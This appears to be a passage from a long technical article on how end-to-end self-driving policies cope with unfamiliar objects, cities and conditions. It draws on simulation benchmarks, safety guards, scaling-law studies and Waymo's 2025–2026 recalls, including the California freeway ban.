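The models coped much better when the changed object called for braking and still looked roughly like something they knew. Gerstenecker and colleagues covered stop signs with textures such as snow and stickers. Unlike attackers of traffic signs, they did not optimise these textures to fool a network. Three of the four models were unaffected, but the fourth, SimLingo, committed stop infractions in 33 per cent of cases, up from 6 per cent. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line. CARLA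 penalises this, though it is less dangerous than driving through.

TransFuser++ and HiP-AD were more likely to respond correctly to deer and zebras, which have long legs like people, than to pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. HiP-AD tended to detect the taller animals as pedestrians and drew the bounding box around their legs. It braked for them despite the wrong label, but this confusion with pedestrians did not help it respond to shorter animals such as crocodiles.

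The models scored highest in the robustness group, where they had to ignore things such as a child printed on a bus stop or a construction site beside the road. TransFuser++ scored 93.7. These scores are weak evidence of understanding, because a policy that ignored every unfamiliar object would pass all five robustness classes. It would also drive into unfamiliar obstacles, as TransFuser++ mostly did. The stop signs and animals are more informative because the car has to respond to them.

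PlanT 2.0 made the opposite mistake, swerving widely around a single mailbox on the centre line, about where CARLA's construction scenarios place a cone. PlanT 2.0 and SimLingo also drove about 10 per cent more slowly on the changed robustness routes, although nothing on those routes required them to slow down.

### Newer policies and added safety checks

Several groups have since tested newer systems on the benchmark. BLUE, from June 2026, adds a small network to SimLingo that decides for each frame whether the model should write out its reasoning before acting. Ling and colleagues had found that writing out the reasoning improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5 per cent of Bench2Drive routes and worsened it on 23.6 per cent. On Fail2Drive's changed routes, BLUE raised success from 55.0 to 59.0 per cent. It gained about as much on the familiar routes, so the relative drop in the harmonic mean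 fell only from 23.1 to 22.7 per cent, and the driver remained almost as sensitive to novelty.

Stronger policies show a similar pattern. TFv6, a successor to TransFuser++, and BridgeDrive, which generates paths with a diffusion model, both succeed on well over 90 per cent of familiar routes, but their success rates fall by more than a fifth on the changed routes. The gap has narrowed most when developers kept the policy unchanged and added a separate check.

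| System | Success, familiar | Success, changed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignDrive | 75.7% | 62.7% | −17.2% |
| BevAD | 83.3% | 68.7% | −17.6% |
| BLUE | 84.0% | 59.0% | −29.8% |
| TFv6 | 93.3% | 70.7% | −24.3% |
| TFv6 with rule-based guard | 92.3% | 81.3% | −11.9% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 74.0% | 52.7% | −28.8% |
| SparseDriveV2 with AutoAgent0 | 85.7% | 81.0% | −5.5% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0% | 75.0% | −21.1% |
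| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 95.3% | 85.3% | −10.5% |

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) describe the guard on TFv6 in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*. It checks each command against five fixed rules and replaces any command that breaks one with the nearest command that doesn't. Most of the rules are based on the formula for braking distance. If an obstacle is *d* metres ahead and the car can brake at *a* m/s², the car can stop in time from a speed of at most √(2*ad*). With 20 metres and 5 m/s², that is 14 m/s, or about 51 km/h. The guard also reacts to solid objects that the radar finds on the planned path, even if they are unlabelled, so it stopped the car in front of the painted wall.

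The guard cut pedestrian collisions from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of routes and collisions with fixed objects from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent. It also slowed the car, so timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points and the share of routes with an infraction for driving too slowly rose from 72 to 92 per cent. The driving score stayed almost level, at 80.0 against 79.5, because it penalises a stalled car as well as a crash. When the policy steered into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car, because it cannot propose a better path.

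*AutoAgent0* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tried to supply that better path. The system scores each path the policy proposes against a separately detected list of objects. If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as reversing or going round, and the system checks the result in the same way. With SparseDriveV2 as the policy, checking alone reduced collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but it also lowered success over all 200 routes from 63.4 to 60.0 per cent, because the car often stopped and did not move again. Better object detection raised success to 74.0 per cent. Adding the recovery manoeuvres raised it to 83.4 per cent, but also increased collisions from 0.050 to 0.145 per route. Choosing a manoeuvre takes seconds, so the method can help a car waiting at a blockage but is far too slow to respond to a child stepping into the road.

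*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest success rate, 96.5 per cent over familiar and changed routes together, with BridgeDrive as the policy. Separate programs for tasks such as passing an obstacle or merging can take over the speed, the steering or both, then hand control back to the policy. This result isn't a clean test of unseen situations, because coding agents had revised the programs using 68 of the benchmark's routes, although the networks' weights stayed fixed. An earlier version, frozen before any revision on Fail2Drive, still produced large gains, raising success from 64 to 82 per cent for a policy called AutoMoT and from 67 to 80 per cent for SimLingo, though SimLingo also benefited from lidar data that it doesn't have on its own.

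### From CARLA to real roads

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation, arguing that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. "Necessary" seems too strong for a policy trained only on real recordings, since CARLA's artificial images might cause errors it would not make on real roads. The claim is more reasonable for the policies they tested, which were trained in CARLA.

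Poor graphics are unlikely to explain the drop for those policies, because the familiar and changed routes have the same graphics and the models drive much better on the familiar ones. PlanT 2.0 is stronger evidence because it doesn't use images. The simulator gives it the true position of each object, yet it had the largest relative drop of the seven. Better cameras or a better object detector would not have fixed that planner. Perception does matter for AutoAgent0, whose success rose from 83.4 to 90.3 per cent when Liu and colleagues gave it the simulator's true scene. That helped because AutoAgent0 has explicit rules for what to do about an object once it has located it, whereas PlanT 2.0 has only what it learned from its training scenes.

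The training data are a better reason for caution. CARLA policies learn from a limited set of scenario templates, and when every construction site has the same layout, a policy can rely on the cones without making errors in training. A company with millions of miles of recordings has construction sites with and without cones, so its policies are less likely to learn that shortcut. More varied data may not remove the underlying weakness, which could reappear with rarer objects. Of the six policies that barely responded to a pedestrian in real images, five had trained on real driving.

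*OpenLongTail* (2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 in simulated rare events, such as encounters with work zones and uncommon vehicles. The model collided in 58.8 per cent of them. After fine-tuning on additional driving data, it collided in between 0 and 11.1 per cent, depending on the data. The results support both sides of this argument, since a large model trained on real driving can still do badly in rare situations, but more data can help a great deal. However, the percentages are consistent with a test of only about 18 scenes. If the added data covered the same kinds of event, the improvement shows that the model learned those events, but is weaker evidence that it would handle kinds nobody thought to include.

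Policies still fail in more realistic simulators. Liu and colleagues also used NavSafe-∞, a photorealistic benchmark of 280 safety-critical scenarios, where the best unaided policy they list succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time and DiffusionDrive 21.0 per cent. The benchmark has no paired familiar routes, so we can't tell whether policies failed because the scenes were unfamiliar or because they were hard. *SimScale* offers some evidence that lessons from simulation carry over to real driving. It reports that training on simulated and real samples together improved several planners on benchmarks built from real driving, by up to 8.6 points on the harder one. However, a simulator could provide useful training data without predicting how often a particular car will fail.

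One way to check a simulator's realism is to measure how a driving policy behaves in it. Waymo's *Drive&Gen* does this for generated video, using statistical measures of end-to-end drivers' behaviour. Gerstenecker and colleagues report no comparable check for their scenarios, and the closest real-world evidence on construction zones comes from Waymo's recalls.

Commercial cars also differ from the bare networks in the first set of results. Waymo, for example, has a separate layer that checks every proposed path, so TFv6 with its guard is a closer comparison than TransFuser++ alone. Even for a closely matched system, the benchmark's averages would not give a crash rate, because Gerstenecker and colleagues chose the 17 classes to expose failures, and the scores are not weighted by how often a driver would meet each one.

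## Driving in a new city, season or light

Fail2Drive put new obstacles on familiar simulated roads, whereas a car that moves to another city or drives into the evening mostly meets familiar objects in unfamiliar surroundings. Several things also tend to change at once. For example, a policy trained in Boston must handle different signs, vegetation and road layouts in Singapore, and traffic that drives on the left.

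### Five conditions, changed up to three at a time

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, tried to separate these changes. They described each environment by five factors: rural or urban roads, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users are cars or animals. They trained small camera policies in one combination, most often a rural road on a dry summer day with cars, then changed one, two or three factors. They tested the policies in closed loop in VISTA, a simulator that redraws real recordings from wherever the policy has steered the car. A run succeeded if the car completed 6.7 seconds without a failure such as leaving the road.

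| Change from the training condition | Average drop in success |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2% |
| Day to night | 31.0% |
| Summer to spring | 15.2% |
| Cars to animals | 10.3% |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6% |
| Dry to rain | 6.9% |
| Rural to urban, and day to night | 28.6% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, and cars to animals | 22.3% |
| Spring to summer, and day to night | 81.0% |

Driving in a city at night reduced performance less than either change alone, whereas adding the two effects would predict a drop of about 62 per cent. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting makes up for some of the darkness. Alternatively, the daytime city recordings may have been unusually hard. Their strongest policy completed 61 per cent of urban runs on a dry day, 81 per cent in rain and 85 per cent at night, though rain shouldn't make city driving easier. Because VISTA works from real recordings,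 each condition probably comes from a different drive on different roads, so part of the 31 per cent drop for urban scenes may reflect the particular streets recorded.

The 81 per cent drop comes from policies trained in spring, while most of the other figures come from policies trained in summer, so it may not mean that the two changes make each other worse. The largest single drop, 84.6 per cent from autumn to spring, also needs caution, because the one autumn-trained policy that Mallak and Maalouf describe had learned from a single recording.

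Success varied widely with the type of network. Averaged over the changed conditions, a simple fully connected network succeeded in 36.9 per cent of runs, a convolutional network in 40.4 per cent, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them, in 57.2 per cent. Mallak and Maalouf then gave the transformer features from large networks pretrained on internet images, without training those networks further. Success rose to 84.0 per cent with DINO, 86.4 with CLIP and 88.5 with BLIP-2. With three factors changed, all three versions stayed above 85 per cent, while the plain transformer fell to 49.4.

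These features take time to compute. The BLIP-2 version needed about 2.4 seconds per decision, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres. DINO took about 40 milliseconds, which is fast enough for driving. Giving the transformer 16 frames instead of one lowered its average to 49.2 per cent. This is consistent with the copycat problem, although the experiment did not test for it.

Mallak and Maalouf report a gain of 11.8 points from using 14 recordings instead of 5, but the 5 were from spring and the 14 from summer. When both sets were from summer, the gain was 4.8 points. A single autumn recording did better than five spring ones, at 51.5 per cent against 45.4. Adding variety had a clearer effect than adding more recordings. When they added night driving and urban daytime driving to the BLIP-2 policy's training, success rose from 81 to 93 per cent in urban rain and from 64 to 88 per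 cent in cities with animals. In the original condition, it fell from 100 to 98.9 per cent.

### From one city to another

In *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026) trained planners in one city and tested them in others without further training, to see whether the image network's pretraining affects the result. In supervised pretraining, the network learns to reproduce human labels on photographs. In self-supervised pretraining, it learns from unlabelled images, for instance by predicting hidden parts of a picture from the rest.

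The first test was open-loop and used nuScenes, which has about two hours of training data from Boston and two from Singapore. A planner called LAW, using a supervised image network and trained on the Boston data, had an average path error of 0.60 metres in Boston and 5.86 metres in Singapore. Its collision rate rose from 0.32 to 6.19 per cent. When the same design was trained on the Singapore data, its path error rose much less, from 0.87 metres in Singapore to 1.11 metres in Boston.

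With a self-supervised network called I-JEPA, pretrained on nuScenes images, the Boston planner's error rose only from 0.79 metres in Boston to 0.95 in Singapore. But when Naeinian and colleagues trained the same variant in Singapore, it transferred badly, with an error of 2.50 metres there and 3.50 in Boston. A variant with square images did the reverse, transferring well from Singapore and badly from Boston. Each figure comes from a single training run, and another of their tables gives the 0.79-metre error as 1.38. They also don't report excluding the test city from the pretraining images, so the network may already have processed pictures of Singapore's streets.

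The second test used NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates each planned path among recorded traffic. Its score, out of 100, combines progress, comfort and time to a possible collision, and drops sharply if the car causes a crash or leaves the road. The results for TransFuser, a planner with cameras and lidar, are more revealing than the nuScenes ones because they cover four cities. These are the scores with supervised pretraining:

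| Training city | Hours | Las Vegas | Boston | Pittsburgh | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | 73 | 89.2 | 67.0 | 55.1 | 45.3 |
| Boston | 12 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 41.5 |
| Pittsburgh | 10 | 68.8 | 55.3 | 52.9 | 43.0 |
| Singapore | 6 | 57.9 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 41.0 |
| All four | 100 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 |

Naeinian and colleagues attribute the weak transfer from Singapore to its small dataset and to left-hand traffic. The scores in the table mainly support the dataset explanation. In Singapore, the local policy scored slightly lower than all three policies trained on right-hand traffic. In Pittsburgh, the policy trained on Las Vegas data also outscored the local one. Training on all four cities instead of only the local one raised the score by 23 points in Pittsburgh and 19 in Singapore. The Singapore scores come from only about an hour of test driving, so small differences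 between them mean little.

Self-supervised pretraining had mixed effects on NAVSIM. In a camera-only version of the planner, one self-supervised network raised the average score in unseen cities by 3 to 5 points, whichever city the training data came from. In the version with lidar, the same network lowered the Singapore-trained policy's average from 48.9 to 33.8. Pretrained features can help, as they did in VISTA, but a developer can't assume they will.

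### Crowded German streets

In the third experiment, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Shift & Drift*) gave planners the true positions of all road users instead of camera images, which isolates the decision about where to drive. The planners came from nuPlan, a collection of drives in the United States and Singapore with its own closed-loop simulator. The researchers converted drone recordings into 1,182 new scenarios: 490 in Sindelfingen, 206 in Stuttgart, 205 in Munich, 101 in Berlin and 180 in San Francisco. The recordings include every road user, even those a parked van would hide from a car.

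| Planner | Method | Score, familiar cities | Score, new cities | Progress relative to the human, new cities | Runs without an at-fault collision, new cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 50% | 89% |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 36% | 86% |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 39% | 89% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 49% | 79% |
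| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 83% | 89% |
| Recorded human | – | 96.4 | 90.7 | 99% | 100% |

Four of the five planners lost about half their score or more. CaRL's lead comes almost entirely from progress, since PDM-Closed and PLUTO were about as good at avoiding collisions. In a second set of runs, where the other vehicles reacted to the car, CaRL still had the best score but avoided at-fault collisions in only 84 per cent of runs, compared with 90 per cent for PDM-Closed. CaRL was also trained on a reward that resembled the benchmark's score, which gives it an advantage over planners trained to copy people.

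The planners did worse in the new cities than in familiar ones, although the test there was easier. Under nuPlan's usual limits, even the recorded humans would have scored only about 65 in the new cities, so Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several of those limits. They let a car stray 3 metres off the drivable area instead of 0.3, and cut the minimum time to a collision from one second to half a second.

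It's harder to say why they did worse, because the new scenarios have many more pedestrians and cyclists as well as new layouts and local driving habits. Canevaro and colleagues leave separating these causes to future work. There is a hint in the results from San Francisco, where PDM-Closed and CaRL had their best scores, 77.8 and 86.5, but PlanTF and Diffusion Planner lost more than half their usual score even though the city is American.

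A separate set of tests pushed the car off its plan by disturbing its acceleration and steering. In one version, the disturbance was independent at every time step. In the other it drifted, like a crosswind, following

dx = −θx dt + σ dW,

where x is the disturbance, dW is a random shock, and θ = 2 per second, so that the effect of a shock fades over about half a second. A disturbance of this kind settles at a typical size of σ/√(2θ), or σ/2. The independent version had a typical size of σ, twice as large, yet it did less harm. At the strongest setting in familiar cities, Diffusion Planner's score fell from 89.9 to 63.4 with independent noise and to 52.9 with drift. CaRL's fell from 93.9 to 88.4 and 87.1.

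Independent pushes partly cancel out, but drift keeps moving the car in one direction, so errors compound as Ross and Bagnell described. The imitation planners had even been trained to recover from shifted positions, but CaRL had explored such positions through its own actions, which probably explains much of its resilience.

### Adapting to the new place

When a company knows where its cars are going next, it can collect data there and retrain. This is domain adaptation, and RoCA, a method from Qualcomm, is a useful example because its experiments separate the value of the method from the value of the data. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, start with an existing planner that turns camera images into tokens, lists of numbers that describe the car and each nearby vehicle. They add a codebook of 7,168 learned tokens, each paired with a recorded path. For a new token e, the method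 picks a group of similar codebook tokens B and predicts a path ŵ and a variance σ²:

ŵ = w̄ + κ(e, B) κ(B, B)⁻¹ W

σ² = κ(e, e) − κ(e, B) κ(B, B)⁻¹ κ(B, e) + σ₀².

Here w̄ is the group's average path, W holds each path's difference from that average, σ₀² is a small noise term, and κ measures the similarity between two tokens, falling towards zero as they move apart. If the scene resembles a stored one, the prediction gives more weight to that scene's path. If it resembles none, κ(e, B) is close to zero, the prediction falls back to the average path, and the variance reaches its maximum.

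During training, the planner learns to agree with these predictions, and the codebook can then be removed, so the car needs no extra computing time. In a new city, the predictions can stand in for human driving that nobody has processed yet, and the variance shows which scenes would be most useful to label. These are the open-loop results for a planner called SparseDrive, trained in Boston and tested in Singapore:

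| Preparation | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, Boston only | 0.90 m | 0.17% |
| RoCA, Boston only | 0.79 m | 0.15% |
| RoCA with unlabelled Singapore images | 0.71 m | 0.13% |
| Ordinary retraining with all Singapore labels | 0.54 m | 0.11% |
| RoCA with 15% of the labels, chosen by variance | 0.56 m | 0.10% |
| RoCA with all Singapore labels | 0.49 m | 0.10% |

Most of the improvement comes from local labels, which help even without RoCA. RoCA's main benefit is that it needs fewer labels. With about a seventh of them, it did nearly as well as ordinary retraining with all of them. Without any adaptation (first row), SparseDrive's error in Singapore was 0.90 metres, and that of VAD, an older planner, was 1.25 metres. The 5.86 metres that Naeinian and colleagues found for the same change of city is therefore not typical of planners. The two groups may have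 averaged the errors differently, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2026) added a closed-loop test in a newer version, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. On Bench2Drive, RoCA modestly raised Orion's driving score, from 77.7 to 80.4. For planners moved from simulated to real images, RoCA cut the error from 0.98 to 0.68 metres before any adaptation. The results for poor light are less convincing. In the 2025 experiments, SparseDrive's error was 0.58 metres on artificially darkened images and 0.65 metres on normal ones, so the darkening can't have been a severe test.

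Developers can also generate the scenes they lack. *SimScale* used simulation for this, and *FPD-Drive* (2026) describes a pipeline based on generated video. The developers specify the road map, the positions of other vehicles and the camera angles, and a video model produces matching footage, which a vision-language model checks before it enters the training set. They added 158,800 generated scenes to about 240,000 existing ones, and 99 per cent of the new scenes were left or right turns, which are rare in recorded driving. The same approach could supply snow or an unusual junction, but only if somebody first thinks of the situation and the video model depicts it correctly.

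### What the scaling curves measure

If varied data helps so much, a company might simply collect more until little is left unseen. Researchers study this with scaling laws, curves that describe how error falls as data or computing power grows. The largest published study for driving comes from Waymo. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers and trained 84 models of different sizes. The models receive the positions of road users, the road layout and the state of traffic lights, and they predict how up to eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. The loss L, which is high when the model gave a low probability to what actually happened, followed

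L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞,

where C is the computing power used in training and b is negative. For ten times the computing power, the best model was about 4.3 times larger and used about 2.8 times as much data.

More computing power doesn't lower the constant L∞. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this floor comes mainly from their limited dataset, overlapping examples and simplified inputs, though it may also reflect real unpredictability in traffic. They also tested the models in closed loop, counting a failure when the car collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell along a similar curve. This is good evidence that scale improves driving in general, but they give no separate curve for rare situations or for a city outside the training data. They note that ordinary behaviour such as driving straight makes up most of the data. Because the models start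 from objects that other software has already detected, the curves can't show whether more data helps a model interpret camera images in fog.

Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA come closer to testing driving in new places in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). They trained camera policies on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries and tested them in areas that the training routes never entered. According to *DriveVLA-W0* (2025), each doubling of the data brought a roughly constant gain in both open and closed loop. However, Naumann and colleagues deliberately gave the test areas the same mix of conditions as the training data, including about 9 per cent night driving and 5 per cent snow or ice. The results therefore apply to new streets under familiar conditions. The paper also plots lane changes and turns separately, but these are ordinary manoeuvres.

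The most direct evidence on rare situations comes from a study with the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained on up to 4 million examples, about 30,000 hours. Open-loop error fell in proportion to the number of examples raised to the power −0.188, so doubling the data cuts the error by 12 per cent, and halving the error takes about 40 times as much data. They found no such law in closed loop, where safety scores rose quickly at first but the gains slowed somewhere between 200,000 and 700,000 examples. This seems to conflict with Waymo's result, but the two groups scored failure differently, and the Li Auto test had only 100 closed-loop scenarios.

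Zheng and colleagues then chose two kinds of side-road scenario that their policy handled badly and increased these scenarios' share of the training data, keeping the total at 2 million examples. Doubling the examples of these scenarios reduced the open-loop error on them by 10 to 17 per cent, and quadrupling them reduced it by 23 to 33 per cent. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples improved performance on these scenarios about as much as doubling the whole dataset would improve it on the average scenario. They also report that, with more data, their models began to combine familiar elements in new scenes.

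Scale alone is therefore an inefficient way to deal with rare situations. An event that occurs once in 100,000 hours would appear only four or five times in Waymo's dataset, and a model could get it completely wrong with almost no effect on the average loss. Targeted collection is far more efficient, provided that someone knows what to look for. Other curves are even less informative about safety. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found that the loss of a 9-billion-parameter video model came within 3.6 per cent of its forecast, but the model doesn't drive, and its loss measures only how well it predicts footage.

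### Waabi's claim about a new truck

Companies sometimes report transfer well beyond these experiments. On 26 June 2026, Waabi (2026) announced that its driving system, trained on a Peterbilt truck, had driven a Volvo truck with different sensors, controls and dimensions "from the very first mile". The company said that it had not retrained the system or used any new real or simulated data, and that the truck drove on highways and city streets without human intervention.

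The announcement gives no mileage, number of trips, routes or weather. The outside support is a quotation from Nils Jaeger, president of Waabi's project partner, Volvo Autonomous Solutions. He called the road tests an important proof point for the partnership but did not repeat the claim that the system needed no new data. That claim also concerns a new vehicle, and the roads may have been familiar. Waabi says its system transfers across environments too, citing its expansion from highways to general surface streets in early 2025, but it gives no figures for that either and doesn't rule out new training data. Comparing human takeovers per thousand miles in the Volvo's first weeks with the Peterbilt's rate on the same roads would have tested the claim about the Volvo.

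## Waymo's recalls and crash record

Waabi published no figures for its truck, but Waymo's safety defect reports are some of the best public evidence of how a commercial driverless system fails. US law requires a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Each report begins a recall. Waymo owns all of its cars and can usually carry out a recall without bringing them in, by sending new software or limiting where and when they may drive.

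Several of the reports concern freeways. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to some customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). A year later, Waymo had stopped freeway rides everywhere, after its cars had entered closed lanes or construction zones at least 24 times.

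### Closed freeway lanes, April to November 2026

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a freeway ramp closure sign and into a construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. The roadworks were planned, so Waymo could in principle have marked them on its maps beforehand. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation learned of and responded to closures.

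A different failure followed in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, when seven cars drove between the cones that closed off a neighbouring lane and entered lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It told NHTSA that the system had wrongly put avoiding other freeway hazards first, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, but did not say how many of the seven cars each explanation applied to. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the 13 spring incidents, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

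Waymo decided on a recall on 8 June. Its first report to NHTSA, dated 17 June, only outlined the remedy, but an amended version of 2 July gave details. The new software was meant to recognise freeway construction zones better and give them more weight relative to other hazards. It also slowed the car whenever it detected that the car might already be in such a zone, which helps regardless of why the car entered it. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks earlier and to give remote workers more scope to help a car that had entered a construction zone.

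The first cars received the software on 16 June, and all driverless-capable cars had it by 29 June. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to return to freeways on 25 June. The local news report *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) puts the return in late July. Both could be right if Waymo reopened its cities in stages, but 25 June is the better date for the repaired system's first return to a freeway.

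The remedy did not solve the problem. Waymo recorded eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, again without collisions or injuries, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. According to the November filing, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo had changed its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". The three cars on 9 November still entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

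News reports disagree about when those last entries happened, and the date affects whether the 6 November software change failed or came too late. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places the Burlingame entries in the previous week, which fits 9 November but not 5 November. The filing is the best evidence because it gives the order of events, with three more entries after the software change. The Associated Press may have had the wrong date, or there may have been an earlier closure that Waymo counted among the eight.

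In a separate incident in early November that did not involve construction, a Waymo car on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to overtake a "traffic break" run by California's highway patrol. In a traffic break, which Hogan describes from experience in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across every lane so that nobody can pass, usually to clear space for work or debris further ahead. The Waymo car moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

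On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. It called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", saying the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, even after the earlier restrictions and corrective action. To lift the order, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The cars may still use ordinary streets. Waymo then suspended freeway driving in the rest of the country too. Until then, it had offered freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

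Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. The first covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the remedy. The second covers intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. This recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo had already finished the update for the second recall on 6 November.

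Reports also give different sizes for Waymo's fleet, usually 3,871 or 4,488 cars. Both figures come from recalls. The June recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems that could use freeways without a driver, and the November recall covered 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Neither figure is an exact count of the cars in service, but the November figure is closer to the size of Waymo's current driverless fleet.

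### Failing to recognise a situation and responding to it wrongly

Two older recalls help to separate the possible causes. Waymo described the first in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could wrongly classify a car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car could drive on while children might be crossing. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

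The first known case was on 22 September 2025. Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while investigating why their cars were passing more school buses, and they had updated every car by 17 November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into this remedy, covering nearly 3,000 cars. Claims Journal reported that most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. The cars may have had a second fault, or the first may have persisted in some situations.

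The other recall followed an incident on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. This measure was temporary, and the final remedy was still in development according to a later letter from NHTSA. The incident was probably not the first, as Traffic Technology Today reported that another empty Waymo had to be pulled from high water on 4 April. The recall's chronology does not include that event.

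| Recall | Date of report | Systems covered | What the car did | Likely kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 10 December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for the bus, then drove on too soon | Wrong response, caused by a wrong prediction |
| Flooded roads | 6 May 2026 | 3,791 | Detected the water, slowed and drove on | Wrong response |
| Freeway construction zones | 17 June 2026 | 3,871 | Passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix; drove between cones in the Bay Area | Recognition in Phoenix; either or both in the Bay Area |
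| Closed freeway lanes | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes | Apparently both |
| Manual traffic control | 19 November 2026 | 4,488 | Followed an officer's directions until the officer was hidden | Losing track of an instruction |

These failures need different repairs. Training on more pictures of closure signs might have helped in Phoenix, but it would not help a car that detects a flood and still drives into it. That car needs a different rule or learned preference about what to do next. A warning system that only flags unfamiliar images would also have helped little at the flood, because the car already had the relevant information.

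The intersection collision doesn't clearly belong to either group. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, which suggests that the car set off once something blocked its view of the officer. If so, it had recognised the instruction and obeyed it at first, but then wrongly treated it as over.

The filings give little support for reading these recalls as failures of a learned driving policy or as the result of unseen situations. In its reports on school buses, flooding and construction zones, Waymo left the field for the cause blank and named the component only as the automated driving system or its software as a whole. That system combines several networks with maps, a layer that checks proposed paths, and remote workers. A closed lane could have been missing from the map or missed by the cameras, or the system could have detected it and the planner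 given it too little weight. The path-checking layer might then have had no rule against entering the lane. Waymo was most specific in the school-bus report, where it attributed the problem to a change in its method for predicting other road users. Waymo has published research on learned prediction, but it did not tell NHTSA whether the changed method was learned.

Cones, closure signs, school buses and police officers are all familiar objects, but the arrangement of cones at freeway speed, or the weaving patrol car, may have been unusual. Waymo did not report how many similar scenes its training data contained. No change on the road caused the school-bus fault, because the buses behaved as they always had and only the software was new.

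The Bay Area incidents have only a limited resemblance to the Fail2Drive results. In Fail2Drive, simulated drivers failed once a construction site lost its cones or its warning sign, but in the Bay Area the cones were in place and the cars drove between them. The recalls are still evidence against interpreting the simulator results to mean that construction zones are a problem only for research models with little training data.

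### What the crash comparison measures

Waymo's general safety record looks far better than its record at closures. Rivers reports the company's latest claim, from September 2026, that its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons*, published the same year, reports more than 200 million driverless miles.

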